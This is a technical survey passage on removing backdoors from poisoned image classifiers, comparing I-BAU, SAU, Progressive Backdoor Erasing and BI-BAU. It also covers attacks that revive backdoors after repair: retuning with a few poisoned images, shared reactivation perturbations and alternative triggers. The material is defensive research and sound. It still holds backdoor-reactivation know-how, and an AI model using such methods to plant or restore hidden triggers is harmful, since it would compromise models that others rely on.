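The most direct method runs the adversarial training loop of Mądry and colleagues on the clean set, starting from the backdoored weights. PGD perturbs each clean image to raise the loss, and the weight update then lowers the loss on the perturbed images.

Wei and colleagues tested this loop as a baseline, with an L∞ radius of 0.2 and five PGD steps. Batch normalisation relies on averages collected during training, so in networks that use it, they kept those averages fixed during the repair to prevent a small set of heavily perturbed images from distorting them.

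After 20 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the loop had cut the ASR from almost 100% to 2.5% for BadNets and 13.7% for LF, but only to 38.0% for Blended. Clean accuracy fell from about 56% to 47%. In a 100-epoch run against Blended, the ASR kept fluctuating and accuracy dropped significantly. Wei and colleagues attribute these results to the gap between adversarial risk and backdoor risk. A ball of radius 0.2 contains many damaging perturbations unrelated to the backdoor, and the loop trains the model on whichever ones PGD finds.

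### One perturbation for all images

A fixed trigger changes every image in the same way, so a defender can narrow the search to perturbations that do the same. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, built the method I-BAU on this idea. (Its six authors include all four designers of the LF trigger.) I-BAU tries to solve

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of H(δ, θ)

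where H(δ, θ) is the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the clean images, with the same δ added to each. The search raises the loss on the correct labels, because the defender does not know which label the attacker chose. The usual radius is 10, which on a CIFAR-10 image would let every value change by about 0.18.

Sharing one δ should also help the repair carry over to images outside the clean set. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error rate on new images carrying the perturbation is at most

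(error rate on the n clean images, counting narrow successes as errors) + 2C(χ + ρ)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

Here C limits the size of the weights and χ the size of the images. A comparable bound for perturbations that differ from image to image has an extra factor of √d in its middle term, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. The guarantee is still weak for small clean sets. With ξ = 0.05, the last term alone is 5 percentage points for 5,000 images and 37 for 100.

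The obvious way to solve the min-max problem is to alternate between finding a universal perturbation and training on it. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times against a BadNets backdoor, using an existing algorithm to find the perturbations. The ASR varied widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. This is partly because the algorithm computes a perturbation for each image and adds them together, and they can cancel each other out.

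### Differentiating through the search

The other problem is the weight update, where ordinary adversarial training treats δ as a constant. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if δ is the true maximiser. Zeng and colleagues reject it because the search rarely finds the true maximiser. They also say that the theorem holds only for convex losses. Convexity is not among the conditions given earlier, but their first reason is enough to reject the shortcut.

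Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the search returns for weights θ. By the chain rule, the full derivative of the loss is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The shortcut keeps only ∂H/∂θ. It omits the term that captures how changing the weights would shift the perturbation the search finds, and how that shift would affect the loss. At a maximum inside the ball, ∂H/∂δ is zero, so the omitted term is zero and the shortcut is exact. If the search stops early, the term can be large.

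Computing dδ/dθ by differentiating every step of the search would take a lot of memory. I-BAU uses the implicit function theorem instead. Suppose ∂H/∂δ = 0 at δ(θ) for every θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

H_δδ · dδ/dθ + H_δθ = 0, so dδ/dθ = −(H_δδ)⁻¹ · H_δθ

where H_δδ and H_δθ are the matrices of second derivatives. Putting this into the chain rule gives the implicit hypergradient.

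There is an awkward point here. The formula for dδ/dθ is exact only where ∂H/∂δ = 0, which is precisely where the term it belongs to vanishes. Zeng and colleagues use it at unfinished points as an approximation, on the grounds that optimisation methods based on second derivatives usually tolerate errors in them. A small example shows how this can help. Take one weight θ and

H = θδ − δ²/2

The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its slope is θ. Suppose θ = 1 and the search stops halfway, at δ = 0.5. The shortcut gives a slope of ∂H/∂θ = δ = 0.5, half the correct value. For the extra term, H_δδ = −1 and H_δθ = 1, so dδ/dθ = 1. Multiplying this by ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 0.5 gives 0.5. Adding the extra term to the shortcut's slope gives 1, the correct value.

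The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic in δ and the ball's boundary doesn't affect the solution. For a real network, the correction is only approximate, and the formula doesn't account for the limit on δ when the best perturbation lies on the boundary.

For CIFAR-10, H_δδ has 3,072 rows and columns, or more than nine million entries. I-BAU never builds it. An iterative solver needs only the product of the matrix with a vector, which backpropagation can supply, and Zeng and colleagues stop the solver after five iterations. One round of I-BAU then runs as follows:

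1. Set δ to zero and raise H by several gradient steps, keeping δ within the L2 ball.
2. Use the solver to approximate the extra term.
3. Add it to the ordinary weight gradient and update the weights.

### How well I-BAU worked

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and gave the defender 5,000 clean images unless stated otherwise. The figures are percentages. "Trojan watermark" is a trigger the attacker optimised for the network.

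| Test | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 12.3 | 84.9 | 83.4 |
| LF, CIFAR-10 | 99.2 | 18.3 | 85.3 | 83.5 |
| Trojan watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| Trojan watermark, 100 clean images | 100.0 | 4.0 | 84.9 | 76.9 |
| Seven triggers with seven targets, CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 13.0 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 99.2 | 3.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

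One round of I-BAU was usually enough against backdoors with a single target. On CIFAR-10, it took about 7 seconds to bring the attack success rate below 20%, compared with 45 seconds for fine-pruning and 385 for Neural Cleanse. The case with seven triggers took more than 200 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues count an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 as a success because random guessing among ten classes would give the same rate. That standard is generous, because a model with 83% accuracy and evenly spread errors would assign any particular wrong label to only about 2% of images. If the ASR excludes images from the target class, a rate of 12% or 18% suggests that part of the backdoor survived.

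I-BAU also worked on some triggers that break its assumption of one additive pattern. With no limit on the L2 norm, it cut the ASR of a published WaNet model from 99.6% to 10.8% and that of an Input-Aware model from 99.2% to 9.6%. In a separate test on GTSRB, the repair worked once the radius exceeded the trigger's L2 norm of 8.7. Increasing the radius reduced accuracy only slightly, so Zeng and colleagues recommend a large one.

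I-BAU seems sensitive to the conditions under which it is run. The same experiments needed more rounds on two other models of graphics card, and Zeng and colleagues advise using the same hardware to reproduce their exact results. I-BAU also did much worse when Wei and colleagues ran it on Tiny ImageNet with a benchmark's default settings, where it left an ASR of 98.3% for BadNets and 93.0% for Blended.

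### Searching for shared mistakes

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), by Wei and colleagues, again uses a separate δ for each image, but looks only for perturbations that make the original and current models misclassify the image in the same way. Their bound on backdoor risk, described earlier, depends mainly on these shared mistakes.

SAU keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model. For a perturbed image x + δ, let p be the current model's class probabilities and q the frozen model's. PGD looks for the δ that maximises

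0.01 · ½ · [CE(p, y) + CE(q, y)] − JS(p, q)

CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label y, so the bracket grows as both models give y less probability. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Subtracting it favors perturbations on which the models agree.

The weight 0.01 makes agreement count for much more than error, but not at the start. The current model begins as an exact copy of the frozen one, so JS and its gradient are zero for every δ. The first search is therefore ordinary PGD on the backdoored model, and the small weight has no effect because sign steps depend only on the gradient's sign. Agreement begins to matter as the repair makes the two models differ.

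Let s be the label that the frozen model gives to the perturbed image. The weight update minimises

CE on the clean image − log(1 − pₛ)

where pₛ is the current model's probability for s. SAU leaves out the second term when s is the correct label. If the frozen model calls a perturbed cat an aeroplane, and the current model gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.9, this term is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1 it is only 0.1. Plain adversarial fine-tuning would insist on "cat", but this loss is equally satisfied if the model moves the probability to "cat", "dog" or "truck".

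Wei and colleagues ran PGD for five steps of size 0.2 in an L∞ ball of radius 0.2. They updated the weights with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001.

### A coarse search

A step as long as the radius leaves very few values within reach. To show why, the table gives the value of one coordinate after a step and projection, starting from δ = 0 and ignoring the pixel limits.

| Value before the step | Gradient positive | Gradient zero | Gradient negative |
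|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2, after clipping −0.4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, after clipping 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Every entry of δ is again −0.2, 0 or 0.2, so further steps can't produce any other value except where the pixel limits apply. For example, a pixel value of 0.1 can fall only to 0, which makes its δ −0.1.

Wei and colleagues do not state where their search starts, but a random start adds little. A coordinate that begins at 0.05 can only take the values 0.05, −0.15, −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The search therefore cannot reproduce most of a faint blend exactly, though it can move in the same direction and overshoot.

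They chose the long step for speed, and it did no visible harm. Halving the step to 0.1 in the same ball gave an average ASR after repair of 2.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5% for the original setting, both using a PreAct-ResNet18, a standard network with batch normalisation. Finding the exact trigger is apparently unnecessary, which fits the evidence that the repair can work even when the trigger lies outside the ball.

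### Results on seven attacks

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on seven backdoor attacks with a 10% poisoning rate and gave every defence 5% of the training images as clean data. The table shows the averages on CIFAR-10 for VGG19, an older network without batch normalisation. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it as a teacher for another.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | R-Acc |
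|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.54 | 94.88 | 4.68 |
| Fine-pruning | 87.20 | 90.47 | 8.68 |
| NAD | 86.27 | 56.52 | 37.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.20 | 55.42 | 36.78 |
| I-BAU | 85.71 | 44.48 | 43.75 |
| SAU | 84.96 | 3.92 | 49.73 |

SAU cut the ASR far more than the other methods did and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, but it restored the correct label to only half of the triggered images. For SIG, the ASR fell to 0.1% but R-Acc was only 10.8%, so the model put almost nine in ten triggered images in a class that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. The update loss allows this because it only trains the current model to give a different answer from the frozen model's. SAU would therefore stop an attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit, but it might not stop one who only wants the sign misread.

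On the PreAct-ResNet18, SAU cut the average ASR from 96.9% to 2.5%, and R-Acc reached 79.7%. Average clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but this understates the typical loss because the SIG model started with unusually low accuracy and gained 4 points from the repair. Over the other six attacks, the average loss was 1.4 points. Losses were larger on Tiny ImageNet, at 5.7 points for Blended and 4.7 for BadNets. A defender who only suspects a backdoor might well lose a similar amount of accuracy by repairing a clean model.

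A lower poisoning rate sometimes made a backdoor harder to remove. When Wei and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10%, SIG still had an ASR of 73.5% on VGG19 after SAU, and LF had an ASR of 44.3% on a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. SAU still cut the BadNets ASR to 2.3% when the attacker had poisoned half of CIFAR-10.

The number of clean images mattered more for accuracy than for the ASR. These are the CIFAR-10 results on the PreAct-ResNet18:

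| Clean images | BadNets: accuracy | BadNets: ASR | Blended: accuracy | Blended: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90.2 | 1.3 | 91.1 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 89.2 | 1.3 | 88.8 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 83.0 | 2.2 | 87.7 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 67.9 | 1.4 | 74.0 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 51.4 | 14.4 | 43.5 | 0.0 |

With ten images, one per class, the repair ruins the model. Small differences in these results mean little, because Wei and colleagues report LF twice under what appear to be the same settings, with 90.3% accuracy in one table and 87.2% in another.

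### Which half of the method does the work

SAU changes both the search and the weight update. To separate their effects, Wei and colleagues combined each version of the search with each version of the update on Tiny ImageNet. They ran each experiment five times with a PreAct-ResNet18, for 20 epochs per run. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Search | Update | BadNets | Blended | LF |
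|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 50.6 / 0.27 | 51.5 / 0.02 | 51.3 / 0.72 |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.2 / 0.30 | 38.4 / 1.77 | 36.7 / 0.17 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 53.1 / 28.57 | 53.2 / 69.22 | 52.6 / 68.65 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.7 / 2.48 | 46.4 / 38.03 | 46.7 / 13.68 |

The bottom row is plain adversarial fine-tuning. Against Blended, it left an ASR of 38.03%, compared with 0.02% for the full method. The search accounts for most of the difference, because changing only the search lowers the ASR to 1.77%. The shared update mainly protects accuracy. With the shared search, accuracy is 13 to 15 points higher under the shared update than under the ordinary one.

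Combined with the ordinary search, the shared update removes less of the backdoor than plain fine-tuning does. Judging from the loss, the likely reason is that the ordinary search attacks only the current model. As the repair proceeds, the search will increasingly find perturbations that fool the current model but not the frozen one. When the frozen model gives the correct label, the second term of the update loss drops out, and the current model learns nothing from the perturbed image. The shared search keeps finding perturbations on which both models make the same mistake.

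### Repair without a clean dataset

The defender may have the training data but not know which images the attacker poisoned. Mu and colleagues designed Progressive Backdoor Erasing for this case. It uses the model to find clean images and the clean images to improve the model:

1. Draw a random sample from the poisoned training set.
2. Run an untargeted attack on each image in the sample, and fine-tune the model on the perturbed images with the labels they carry.
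3. Fine-tune it again on the unperturbed sample, to recover clean accuracy.
4. Pass every training image through the original and the repaired model, and compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of class scores.
5. Take the images with the highest similarity as the new sample, and return to step 2.

The ranking in step 4 works because the repair should change the scores of triggered images much more than those of clean ones. In the early rounds, when the repair is still poor, the defender keeps only the top 10% or 20% of the training set. In later rounds, the defender keeps up to 70%. A defender who already has clean images needs only steps 2 and 3, run once.

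In an example with Blended on CIFAR-10, the ranking's average precision (maximum 1) rose from 0.25 to 0.93 over the rounds. This score must measure how well the ranking finds poisoned images, because 90% of the data is clean and even the worst possible ranking would score about 0.75 for finding clean ones.

The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed between 93.0% and 94.3% after every repair.

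| Trigger | Before | Full loop, no clean data | One pass with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| SIG | 99.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Input-Aware | 99.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| WaNet | 99.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

BadNets was the hardest backdoor to remove without clean data. Mu and colleagues explain that a few poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor triggered by a visible patch, and the ranking never filters them all out. Training on any that remain in the sample in step 3 restores the backdoor. The loop also reduced accuracy more on GTSRB, where the BadNets model fell from 99.0% to 90.1%.

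The Input-Aware accuracy and ASR are identical to two decimal places with and without clean data, including on GTSRB. These matching results probably come from a single experiment, so they don't show whether the loop works without clean data. All these results also depend on the perturbation settings that Mu and colleagues tuned to each backdoor.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Each of these methods did best, or close to best, in its own paper. The older methods' results depended heavily on who ran them. Mu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both tested repairs of a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18, a 10% poisoning rate and 5% of the data as clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights. The figures are ASR after repair, in percent.

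| Method | Mu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 1.6 | 97.7 |
| ANP | 1.8 | 84.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.6 | 99.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.9 | 99.3 |

Some of the gap arises because Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if it first detects a backdoor, and in the tests by Wei and colleagues it evidently found none in this model and returned it unchanged. They also used a fairly strong blend, which they describe as very challenging for every defence, and the other group's blend may have been easier to remove. For ANP they fixed the pruning threshold, because the default procedure chooses it using the test data, which would have given ANP an unfair advantage.

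A shared benchmark removes some of this freedom. BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, for 11,492 pairs across different models, datasets and poisoning rates. Wei and colleagues took their attacks and most of their baseline settings from it. But the two groups share members, so BackdoorBench is not an independent check on SAU.

A survey by Dunnett and colleagues, at an Australian university and the national research agency CSIRO, covers 18 ways of repairing a model, including I-BAU, SAU and Progressive Backdoor Erasing. The team is independent of all three methods and tested 16 of the 18 in 122,236 experiments with eight attacks, three datasets and four network architectures. Many methods gave some protection, but the amount varied considerably with the setting. Most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones in overall performance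 or consistency. The tests assume that the defender has clean images, so they do not cover the loop that works without them.

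## Whether the backdoor is gone after the repair

A low ASR after a repair shows that the known trigger no longer works, but other evidence is needed to show that the model has lost the planted behaviour. The trigger's link to the target label may be too weak to change the model's answer, yet strong enough for a little training or a different input pattern to bring the behaviour back.

### Retuning a repaired model

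In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned repaired models for five epochs on a small dataset that included a few poisoned images, then measured the ASR again. They call this the retuning attack. On CIFAR-10, the dataset had 1,000 images, of which at most ten were poisoned.

They ran the same test on a clean model and on a model repaired by "exact purification", which fine-tunes on real triggered images with their correct labels. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, so it is a best case. The table gives ASR in percent before and after retuning. LC is an attack that leaves the poisoned images' labels correct, and BTI-DBF is a repair that reconstructs the trigger.

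| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images used | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Clean model | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
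| PAM | 1.1 → 3.9 | 1.7 → 2.7 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 4.9 → 8.3 |

PAM, their own repair, trains on reconstructed triggered images but computes each gradient at weights shifted part of the way back towards the backdoored model. This pushes the repaired weights further from the backdoored ones.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten attacks. Its introduction reports that retuning raised the ASR above 80% in most cases for BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, while clean models resisted the retuning. But in the detailed CIFAR-10 results, only 12 of the 30 combinations of attack and defense exceed 80%, and the average ASR is 68% for BTI-DBF, 51% for ANP and 78% for SAU.

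The two groups' results also differ for particular repairs. After ANP, retuning restored the BadNets backdoor to 100% in one set of experiments and to 3.6% in the other. After PAM, it restored the backdoor to 3.9% in the first set and 58.1% in the second. Both groups used a ResNet-18 and five triggered images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, or ten images, which may be a mistake for the 2% that Min and colleagues used. If it isn't, the difference could explain part of the disagreement.

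### Hidden remains or faster relearning?

Min and colleagues take the quick return of the backdoor as a sign that its features survived the repair. The clean model learned almost nothing from the same few images, so the repaired weights probably still hold at least some information about the trigger.

Weights can hold information about a backdoor even when no input can activate it. Suppose the neurons that detect a checkerboard patch remain after the repair, but the weights connecting them to the target label fall to zero. No perturbation can then use those neurons to reach the target label. Retuning only has to restore the connection, which takes far less training than building a new detector. In this example, the harmful behaviour is absent until somebody trains the model again, even though the detector is still there.

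Min and colleagues used few poisoned images, partly because ten BadNets images would have significantly raised the ASR of a clean model as well. The test therefore compares how quickly two models learn the same trigger, and a clean model passes only below a certain number of images.

Exact purification is an awkward benchmark for erasure because it teaches the model to give triggered images their correct labels, which retuning then has to undo. The clean model never had that training, which may be why the purified model resisted retuning on Blended slightly better. But after a similar best-case repair by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, retuning with two poisoned images raised the ASR of Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection, from 2.6% to 70.8%. Either training on the real trigger failed to erase that backdoor, or Refool is very easy to learn.

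Min and colleagues mixed each repaired model's weights with the backdoored model's in varying proportions. For most repairs, the ASR recovered to more than 20% by the time the backdoored model's share passed one half. After exact purification, it stayed low until that share exceeded about 80%. By this measure, the ordinary repairs evidently stop closer to the backdoored model, which would make relearning quick even if no working part of the backdoor survives.

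A useful further control would be to retune a repaired model on a new trigger. If the model learned the new trigger as fast as it relearned the old one, the repair must have made it easier to retrain in general, and the speed of relearning would not be evidence about the old backdoor.

Retuning is a realistic threat when the user fine-tunes a repaired model on data an attacker can tamper with. Otherwise it is mainly a diagnostic test, since anyone who can freely retrain the model could plant a new backdoor anyway.

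### Perturbing the old trigger

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tests repaired models against an attacker who can change the input but not the weights. The attack starts from images that already carry the original trigger. It uses PGD to find one perturbation, shared by all the images and within an L∞ radius of 0.05 (about 13/255), that makes the repaired model output the target label. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average ASR from 2.1% to 91.5% for models repaired with SAU and from 6.8% to 84.8% for those repaired with I-BAU.

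They also attacked clean models. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over the attacks and, for the repaired models, over six repairs.

| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |

Much of the attack's success therefore does not come from a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the models repaired by I-BAU were no easier to attack than clean ones. The old backdoor might explain the gap between the columns, which ranges from 9 points on CIFAR-10 to 31 on Tiny ImageNet.

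Min and colleagues trained a small network to produce a perturbation for each image, with an L∞ radius of 16/255, that would make the repaired model imitate the outputs of its retuned version. They met the same problem, that the perturbations also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for fooling the exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. With the penalty, the perturbations raised the ASR of repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points but rarely fooled clean models.

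This is better evidence of something specific to the repaired models, though the penalty favors that result. Any two networks have somewhat different weaknesses, so similar training might also produce perturbations that fool one clean model and spare another. Without a comparison between two clean models, it is hard to say how much of the 66 points comes from the backdoor.

### Triggers unlike the original

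In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) used PGD to audit repaired models without placing the original trigger on the image. They use the term "alternative trigger" for a different perturbation that activates the same backdoor.

In their untargeted searches on backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the target label was among the least common results, at 1.03% for WaNet, whereas Mu and colleagues had found it in more than 40% of cases. The backdoors may not be comparable, because the networks in the newer experiments started from ImageNet weights and the WaNet trigger worked only 60% of the time. Either way, an auditor who relied on untargeted PGD would have missed these backdoors.

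Abad and colleagues therefore aimed the search at the target label and added a term that steers the model's features. The features φ are the 512 numbers that reach the final layer. The auditor averages them over a set of clean images, then over the same images with the original trigger. Subtracting the first average from the second and scaling the result to length 1 gives the backdoor direction, d. PGD then maximises

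−CE(x + δ, t) + β · φ(x + δ) · d

where CE(x + δ, t) is the model's cross-entropy for the target label t, and β sets the strength of the steering. The search took 200 steps of size 2/255 in an L∞ ball, usually with β = 1. It needs both the original trigger and the target label. It can show that a repair was incomplete in an experiment, but a defender who knows neither could not run it.

The table shows success rates, in percent, on CIFAR-10 after two repairs, NAD and BAN. BAN fine-tunes the model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons.

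| Backdoor | After BAN: original trigger | After BAN: new perturbations | After NAD: original trigger | After NAD: new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

In their introduction, Abad and colleagues say that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after defences. None of these eight results reaches that level, but some of their other results do. In one experiment, they fine-tuned backdoored models on the new perturbations with correct labels and then searched again. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the second search succeeded on 97% of images for BadNets, 95% for Blended and 99% for WaNet, but only 10% for Input-Aware.

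Those high figures are weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because fine-tuning on a fixed set of perturbations would probably not make a clean model robust either.

### Does the feature direction identify the backdoor?

A perturbation might make a model classify a cat as a dog by imitating the features of real dogs, or by producing the features that the trigger produces. Abad and colleagues use d to tell these apart, since a perturbation that exploits the backdoor should move the features along d.

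To check that d affects the model's predictions, they took 100 CIFAR-10 images and moved their features directly along d. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

This shows that moving along d leads to the target label, but so would moving towards real images of the target class, and the two directions may overlap. Suppose the final layer computes the "dog" score as the sum of two features, one for real dogs and one for the trigger. If the trigger shifts these features by (3, 4), then d is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary adversarial perturbation that shifts them by (5, 0) leaves the trigger feature unchanged, yet its cosine with d is 0.6.

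High alignment with d in the steered search is also unsurprising, because the objective rewards it. Ordinary targeted PGD is a fairer test, and its perturbations were less aligned with d in every setting. Abad and colleagues still consider the two searches similar enough to conclude that both reach the backdoor region. However, when they explain alternative triggers, they define this region as all features that the final layer assigns to the target label, so every successful targeted attack reaches it, even if the model has no backdoor.

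Abad and colleagues tested only the original trigger on clean models, where it succeeded at about the rate of chance. This confirms that the trigger is harmless unless somebody has planted the backdoor. It does not show how often targeted PGD would reach the same label in a clean model, or how well its perturbations would align with a direction towards real images of that class. Zhu, Liang and Wu's 85% success on clean CIFAR-10 models suggests that PGD could reach the label often, particularly as Abad and colleagues allow a different perturbation for each image.

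The radius affects how much the search can reveal. The next table gives the success rate, in percent, of ordinary targeted PGD on backdoored ResNet-18 models before any repair.

| Dataset | Radius | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98.2 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 | 34.5 | 91.5 | 50.6 | 10.7 |
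| Tiny ImageNet | 32/255 | 93.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 68.8 |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network already loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so success rates near 100% are weak evidence that a backdoor remains. The Tiny ImageNet results at 8/255 are more informative. Blended reached 91.5% and BadNets 34.5% with the same architecture and target label, so the type of backdoor probably made a large difference. At 32/255 the gap almost disappears. Auditing a model at a small radius and comparing the result with a clean model's at the same radius would be much more convincing than showing a high success rate at a large radius.

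Abad and colleagues give 32/255 as the radius for their main results and 8/255 as their default, but they don't say which they used after BAN and NAD. If they used 32/255, the success rates in that table would be unremarkable.

### A stricter definition of removal

Zhu, Wei and colleagues define unlearning as complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model trained only on clean data, on both clean and triggered images. This is stricter than requiring a low ASR, since the repaired model must classify a triggered cat as the clean model would, usually as a cat.

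The definition concerns only outputs on two sets of images, so a model could satisfy it and still relearn the backdoor quickly or respond to an alternative trigger. A defender cannot directly check whether a model meets the definition, because the defender has neither the clean model nor the trigger.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues derive a repair by treating the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning as three tasks that the model learns in sequence. Learning a new task often makes a network forget an earlier one, and they want the unlearning to make it forget only the backdoor. Their derivation assumes that the network's output changes linearly with its weights, and that the clean task and the backdoor change the weights in perpendicular directions. The unlearning task should then reverse the backdoor's change without disturbing the clean task.

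From this they argue that a useful perturbed image x + δ must meet two conditions:

- The backdoored model assigns it to the target label.
- A clean model still assigns it to its correct label.

An ordinary adversarial example may meet only the first condition. The clean model is unavailable, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair instead.

### The changed PGD objective

BI-BAU's search maximises

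−CE(b(x + δ), t) − D + A

where b is a frozen copy of the backdoored model and t the target label. The first term rewards perturbations that activate the old backdoor.

D keeps the image recognisable to the current model. It is 0.8 times the current model's cross-entropy for the correct label, plus 0.2 times the divergence between the current model's probabilities on the perturbed image and the frozen model's probabilities on the original.

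A steers the features, as in the audit by Abad and colleagues, but without using the real trigger:

A = Δz · (w_b − w) − cos(γ + k · 90°)

Here Δz is the change in the features, w_b and w are the final-layer weights of the frozen and current models, and γ is the angle between Δz and the original features. The weight difference is a proxy for the backdoor's direction, and it is zero at the start of the repair, when the two models are identical. The cosine part is largest when γ = 180° − k · 90°, which steers the search toward changes perpendicular to the image's original features when k = 1 and opposite to them when k = 0.

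When the target label is unknown, the first term becomes +CE(b(x + δ), y), which pushes the frozen model's prediction away from the correct label y. The weight update then trains the current model to give perturbed images their correct labels. Two penalties discourage changes to weights that matter for clean images and encourage changes to weights that matter for perturbed ones.

SAU looks for mistakes that both models share, while D rewards perturbations that the current model already classifies correctly. The model should learn little from such perturbations alone, and the ablation on four attacks supports this. Adding D and the penalty that protects clean accuracy to plain adversarial training raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.1%, but also raised the ASR after retuning from 65.7% to 74.6%. Adding A and the other penalty instead cut the ASR to 6.8%, with accuracy at 80.8%. Adding all four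 gave an ASR of 5.5% and accuracy of 84.2%.

The search takes 20 steps of size 2 under an L∞ bound of 25. Zhu, Wei and colleagues confirm that pixel values range from 0 to 255, so the radius is 25/255, or about 0.098. That is three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius and about half of SAU's.

### BI-BAU before and after reactivation

The table gives averages, in percent, over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Every repair used clean images equal to 5% of the training data. The last column uses the perturbation network of Min and colleagues, and the BI-BAU row is for the version that is not given the target label.

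| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning | ASR with perturbation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | – | – |
| Real trigger, correct labels | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9 | 25.5 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
| BI-BAU | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |

BI-BAU comes close to the best-case repair but lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points. Its weakest result here is against SIG, where retuning raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 33.8%.

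The method did worse in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, retuning raised its average ASR from 4.4% to 31.9%, and the ASR of the SIG backdoor returned to 96.7%. Accuracy had already fallen from 47.8% to 36.3%. The version that is given the target label kept the average ASR to 13.5% after retuning, with accuracy of 33.7%. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, retuning raised the ASR of BadNets from 3.3% to 55.0% when the target label was unknown.

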